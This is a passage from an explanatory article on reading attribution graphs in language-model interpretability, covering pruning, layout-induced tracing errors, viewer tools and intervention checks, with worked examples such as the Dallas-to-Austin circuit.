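For example, suppose an output receives equal input from two features, C and D. C receives 6 units from B and 4 from F, and D receives 6 from A and 4 from E. C and D each have an influence of 0.5, so A and B each have 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.3, and E and F each have 0.2. A, B, C and D account for 1.6 of the total influence of 2.0, or exactly 80 percent, so pruning removes E and F. In the pruned graph, A is the only node that leads to D, although it supplies only 60 percent of D's input.

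With the default settings, pruning typically leaves about a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. The result depends heavily on the threshold in the third step. Ameisen and colleagues pruned the graph for one prompt, in which the model completes an acronym, at four different levels:

| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
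| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

The completeness score estimates how much of the input to important nodes comes from interpretable nodes that remain in the graph. A graph with 27 nodes is much easier to trace than one with 236, but it explains a third less. A researcher who prunes a graph heavily to avoid misreading lines may remove the dependency they were looking for.

The acronym graph is a small one, since pruned graphs often have hundreds of nodes. *DifFRACT* (2026) gives detailed counts for a different kind of model, FLUX.1 schnell, which generates images. These are the average numbers of edges in 51 graphs for the image-processing part of the model and 35 for the text-processing part:

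| Stage | Image part | Text part |
|---|---|---|
| Before pruning | 1,814,092 | 1,466,397 |
| After merging positions | 274,041 | 414,681 |
| After pruning | 20,713 | 55,381 |

The median pruned graph had 310 nodes for the image part and 493 for the text part. Dividing the median number of edges by the median number of nodes gives about 53 edges per node for the image part and 124 for the text part. Yoghourdjian's networks had at most six edges per node, and people began to fail at around 200 edges in total, while the smallest pruned graph in *DifFRACT* has 8,436 edges.

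People who work with the graphs find them hard to read. Ameisen and colleagues write that a pruned graph still contains "too much information to interpret all at once". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used the graphs to study Claude 3.5 Haiku and got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. When the method works, a trained reader can spot the key mechanisms in under ten minutes and usually understands the overall picture within one to two hours. Much of that time probably goes into interpreting features rather than following lines, but the researchers did not measure the two separately.

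### Layout by token and layer

In the usual layout, the prompt runs along the bottom and the output is at the top. Each feature is in the column of the token at which it is active. Ameisen and colleagues set a feature's height by its layer, while Lindsey and colleagues set it by the number of edges on the longest path from the prompt to the feature. In both versions every edge runs upwards, so readers at least know which direction to trace.

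Lindsey and colleagues observe that the column for the last token often contains features at every height, while the columns for earlier tokens typically contain them only near the bottom. Much of the graph is therefore packed into one column, with several features side by side at the same height.

Suppose A and B are two such neighbours, 10 units apart, and C and D are directly above them in the next layer, 100 units higher. The true edges run from A to D and from B to C. Each edge moves 10 units sideways as it climbs 100, so it leans about 5.7 degrees from the vertical. The edges lean in opposite directions and cross at about 11 degrees. Other arrangements give these angles:

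| Position of C and D relative to A and B | Distance between neighbours | Crossing angle |
|---|---|---|
| One layer up, same column | 10 units | 11 degrees |
| One layer up, same column | 50 units | 53 degrees |
| Three layers up, same column | 10 units | 4 degrees |
| One layer up, 300 units to the right | 10 units | 1 degree |

The last row represents edges between the columns of two different tokens. These edges run almost parallel and are never more than about three units apart.

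In Huang's controlled experiment, crossings stopped slowing people down when the lines crossed at about 70 degrees. For lines between layers 100 units apart to cross at that angle, neighbouring nodes would have to be 70 units apart. A row of ten features would then be 630 units wide, and every token needs its own column.

A layout program could remove the crossing by swapping C and D. But in a graph with dozens of edges per node, the swap would also move the other edges attached to C and D and might create more crossings than it removes.

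Edges can also skip layers. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the unfinished sentence "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and the model correctly added "Austin". They found a path from features for Dallas through features for Texas to the output, and direct edges from the Dallas features to the output. If the Dallas, Texas and output nodes lie on a straight line, the direct edge runs behind the Texas node, and the reader sees only the two-step path.

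This resembles false attachment, except that both steps of the path are real and the reader misses the direct edge. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that the model combines two-step reasoning with a shortcut, but a reader who missed that edge would think the model relied on the two steps alone.

### Viewers

Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source program that builds attribution graphs and displays them in the viewer that Ameisen and colleagues published. The viewer has four panes:

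- The first contains the entire pruned graph. Readers can click on a node to select it, or filter the graph further.
- The second lists the nodes that most affect the selected node and those that it most affects.
- The third describes the selected feature, with examples of text in which it is most active.
- The fourth contains a smaller graph of the nodes that the reader has chosen to keep, called pinned nodes, with weighted edges between them.

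Hanna and colleagues do not say whether the first pane shows all the edges before the reader selects a node. If it does, the reader first sees a dense tangle of lines, but can use the list in the second pane instead of tracing them by eye.

Neuronpedia, a website for studying the insides of language models, offers the same functions for two small models, Gemma-2 (2B) and Qwen-3 (4B), and requires no programming. A language model writes the feature descriptions there, and users can save and share their graphs. Anthropic has put graphs on the site that its researchers had not yet analysed, and invited others to look for interesting circuits in them. Readers of those graphs at first have no published summary to check their reading against.

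Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas analysis with Gemma-2 (2B). The version of the graph they share has 26 pinned nodes. They grouped 19 of these into five supernodes, including one for Texas and one for capital cities, which leaves twelve boxes.

One feature appears twice among the pinned nodes, at the word "Dallas" and at the word "is" that follows it. Only the first copy belongs to the Texas group. Lindsey and colleagues often found the same feature active at several neighbouring tokens. A reader who looks up a connection in the list therefore has to check the token as well as the description, or they can pick the wrong node even without tracing a line.

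### One crossing, two readings

In the small example, the edges run from A to D and from B to C. A reader who switches lines at the crossing believes instead that A affects C and B affects D.

The mistake changes what the reader should expect from an intervention, an experiment in which researchers change a feature's activity and measure what happens in the model. C and D each receive 10 units of input, 6 of them through the edges in question. Assume that 4 units are still enough to keep either feature active, and that no other paths connect the four. These are the inputs that each reading predicts:

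| Suppressed | Reading | Input to C | Input to D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Either | 10 | 10 |
| A | Correct | 10 | 4 |
| A | Switched at the crossing | 4 | 10 |
| B | Correct | 4 | 10 |
| B | Switched at the crossing | 10 | 4 |
| A and B | Either | 4 | 4 |

A reader who has confused the edges of A and B can discover the mistake by suppressing A alone, because D falls and C does not. Suppressing A and B together doesn't expose the mistake, because the expected result is the same under both readings. Ameisen and colleagues usually suppress whole groups of features at once, and an experiment on a group that contains both A and B can't show that someone has confused their edges.

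Researchers can't detect the mistake from the model's output either. C and D contribute equally to it, so suppressing A reduces the output by the same amount whether A acts through C or D. Lindsey and colleagues generally regard effects on the output as the most important evidence that a graph is right, partly because outputs are easy to interpret. To check whether someone has read a line correctly, though, researchers have to measure C and D separately.

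Lindsey and colleagues made such measurements for the Dallas prompt. In their graph, the Dallas features lead to the Texas features, and features for the word "capital" lead to "say a capital" features, which prepare the model to name a capital. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became less active and the "say a capital" features hardly changed. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the "say a capital" features became less active and the Texas features hardly changed. A reader who had switched the two connections would have predicted the opposite both times.

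In that case, the mistake was also visible in the output. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, as we would expect if Dallas determines which state the model represents. If Dallas had led to "say a capital" instead, the model should have stopped naming capitals, as it did when the researchers suppressed "say a capital" directly.

These experiments tested whether the graph matched the model, not whether people read the graph correctly. They also used features with very different meanings. Few people would believe that Dallas leads to "say a capital" and not to Texas, so the labels alone would probably have made a reader who traced the wrong line look again. A reader who confused two features with nearly the same label would not have that clue.

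### Checking with the weight list and an intervention

The weight list is the quickest way to check a connection. When the reader selects A, the list includes D with a weight of 6, but not C. Selecting C shows that its input comes from B. The software takes these connections from the data behind the drawing, so crossing lines don't affect them.

The list contains the strongest connections, and pruning has already removed many weaker ones, so a node missing from it may still have an effect. In the example, the list for D would include A but not E, which supplies 40 percent of D's input. A reader who took the list to be complete would expect D to fall to zero when A is suppressed, but it would fall only to 4.

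An intervention takes more work but also tests the graph. Ameisen and colleagues usually keep the attention patterns fixed in these experiments too, so the direct effect of A on D follows from the same connection strength that determined the edge's weight. They acknowledge that such an experiment is almost certain to confirm a direct edge, which makes it weak evidence about how the model works. This is an advantage for a reader who only wants to check that they followed the right line, because if they suppress A and D stays the same, they have probably misread the graph.

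However, suppressing A could lower C even without a direct edge between them, if A affects another feature, G, in a layer between them and G affects C. Researchers can exclude such indirect effects by holding the MLPs in the layers between A and C at fixed values.

The size of the intervention also matters. Setting A to zero removes 6 units from D's input, which may not be enough to change the model's output. Ameisen and colleagues often set a feature to the negative of its normal activity instead. A would then subtract 6 units rather than add them, which would bring D's input to −2 and switch D off. In some experiments they needed even larger negative values to get a visible effect.

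It makes sense to check the list before running the intervention, because the two find different mistakes. If the reader's interpretation doesn't match the list, the reader has misread the graph. If it matches the list but not the result of the intervention, the graph itself may misrepresent the model. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in the graph with the measured effect of switching the first feature off. Across 20 prompts, the rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph is a good but imperfect guide to what the model does.

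### Errors along a path

An explanation of a model's output usually depends on a chain of edges, and one wrong edge is enough to spoil it. Suppose a reader takes the wrong line on 3 percent of edges, independently each time. The chance of following a whole path correctly is then 0.97 multiplied by itself once for every edge:

| Edges on the path | Chance that the reader follows all of them correctly |
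|---|---|
| 1 | 97% |
| 3 | 91% |
| 6 | 83% |
| 12 | 69% |

The 3 percent is only an illustration, because nobody has measured the real rate for attribution graphs. Slips are also unlikely to be independent. If five edges of a six-edge path are easy to follow and the sixth has a 17 percent chance of a slip, the reader still gets the whole path right 83 percent of the time, but looking up the sixth edge in the weight list removes the whole risk. If all six edges are equally difficult, looking up one raises the chance of success only to 86 percent.

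Readers are less likely to make a mistake when tracing a shorter path. Ameisen and colleagues report an average path length of 2.3 edges in a graph made with their cross-layer transcoder, and 3.7 in a graph of the same prompt made with a separate transcoder for each layer. At an error rate of 3 percent per edge, a reader would trace paths of these lengths correctly about 93 and 89 percent of the time.

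Part of the difference comes from repetition. One graph with separate transcoders contained a path of seven edges made up entirely of features for Copenhagen, which the cross-layer transcoder reduced to features in the first layer. Mistaking one Copenhagen feature for another would hardly change the explanation, so the longer path is less risky than its length suggests.

Readers of an attribution graph may also be less likely to notice a tracing error than the people in Huang's experiments, who had to turn back if they followed a crossing edge. Pruning removes the nodes with little influence on the output, and nearly all the remaining nodes lead to it. A reader who switches from one line to another by mistake can therefore still reach the output, with only one false edge in the chain.

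### Where readers still have to trace lines

Ameisen, Lindsey, Hanna and their colleagues did not test how accurately people read attribution graphs. The idea that readers confuse the lines is inferred from experiments with other diagrams, and there are good reasons to doubt that it applies here.

Most participants in those experiments had seconds or minutes with an unfamiliar network, and in many of the experiments they could not select anything. Someone who studies an attribution graph may spend an hour or two on it, knows what the nodes mean and can select any of them. With the weight list, they can follow a six-edge path in six selections without tracing any lines. Dawson and colleagues found that highlighting the relevant part of a network reduced errors even though people still had to trace some of it, and a list of connections should help more. People who use the viewer as intended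 therefore probably make few wrong-edge errors.

However, the viewer takes practice. Lindsey and colleagues call it "fairly complex" and present all their main results in simplified diagrams so that readers don't need it. Anyone who reads only the diagrams has to follow the arrows by eye. Judging by Huang's experiment with small networks, this should be easy in a diagram with about a dozen boxes.

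Static pictures of larger graphs are more concerning. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), for example, includes a screenshot of its viewer showing the graph for a prompt about the opposite of "large". Readers can't select a node or change the pruning on a printed page, so to follow a connection that the text doesn't mention, they have to trace it by eye.

People also still choose what goes into the simplified diagrams. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to models that process images as well as text. In that work, software removes the weak edges, and human experts then derive the final circuit from the graph. If an expert misread a connection at this stage, the mistake would end up in the diagram and mislead anyone who relied on it.

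Some newer tools reduce this risk by calculating the connections. *CLT-Forge* (2026) has a viewer in which users can group features, connect the groups with edges and intervene on a whole group. The software then calculates the effects, which should expose any connection the user drew by mistake.

Other methods automate the grouping. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2025) groups features by how they respond to a set of related prompts. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (Patel, Zhang and Hu, 2026) uses a language model to briefly describe each feature and then sort the descriptions into groups. This costs about 5 cents for a graph with 40 to 80 features and 60 cents for one with about 585, whereas annotating a graph fully by hand can take a researcher one to two hours.

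Patel and colleagues compared a model's groups of features with groups people had made for 15 graphs. When given every feature in a graph, the model sorted an average of 208 into about eight groups. Eight groups drawn as boxes have at most 28 pairs to connect, so the lines should be easy to follow.

To test the groups, a language model read the description of a group and ten descriptions of features, then picked the one feature it judged to belong to the group. It was right 67 percent of the time with the human groups and 81 percent with groups made from the 50 most influential features. These scores show that the groups have coherent meanings, but nobody tested whether people understand the resulting diagrams correctly.

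A diagram that groups features can also suggest a false dependency to someone who reads every line correctly. Suppose a Texas group contains two features that do not affect each other. Dallas affects only the first, and only the second affects Austin. The diagram has arrows from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, so Dallas appears to affect Austin through Texas, even though no path through the individual features connects them.

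Ameisen and colleagues generally try to group features that promote each other, which makes this less likely. Patel and colleagues sort features by their descriptions alone and acknowledge that their method ignores the connections between features.

The method found a group for the intermediate step, such as the state, in 97 of 100 questions like the one about Dallas. Suppressing that group made the correct answer less likely, and doubling its activity made the correct answer more likely. These results show that the Texas group contributes to the answer, but not that Dallas activates the same Texas features that lead to Austin. A reader has to open the group and look up each feature's connections to find that out.
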